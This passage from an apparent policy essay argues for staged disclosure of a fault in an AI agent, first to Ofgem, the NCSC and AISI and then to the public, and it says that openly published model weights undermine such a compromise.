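A sensible compromise is to share the information in stages. The company could immediately give the full details to Ofgem, the NCSC and AISI, which could warn other companies that use the same model or sensor. The investigators could publish the report once those companies had protected their agents. The delay needs a firm limit, though, because a company embarrassed by its agent's mistake has a reason to say that publication is still too dangerous.

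The compromise does not work for models whose developers publish the weights. Researchers can study such a model in depth, retrain it and test a fault without asking the developer's permission. Attackers can do the same on their own copies, which neither the developer nor a government can withdraw. Narayan acknowledged in October that openly distributed models make it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island". The decision to publish the weights is therefore the last chance to weigh the benefit to researchers against the help to attackers, and no UK law currently requires the developer to do so.
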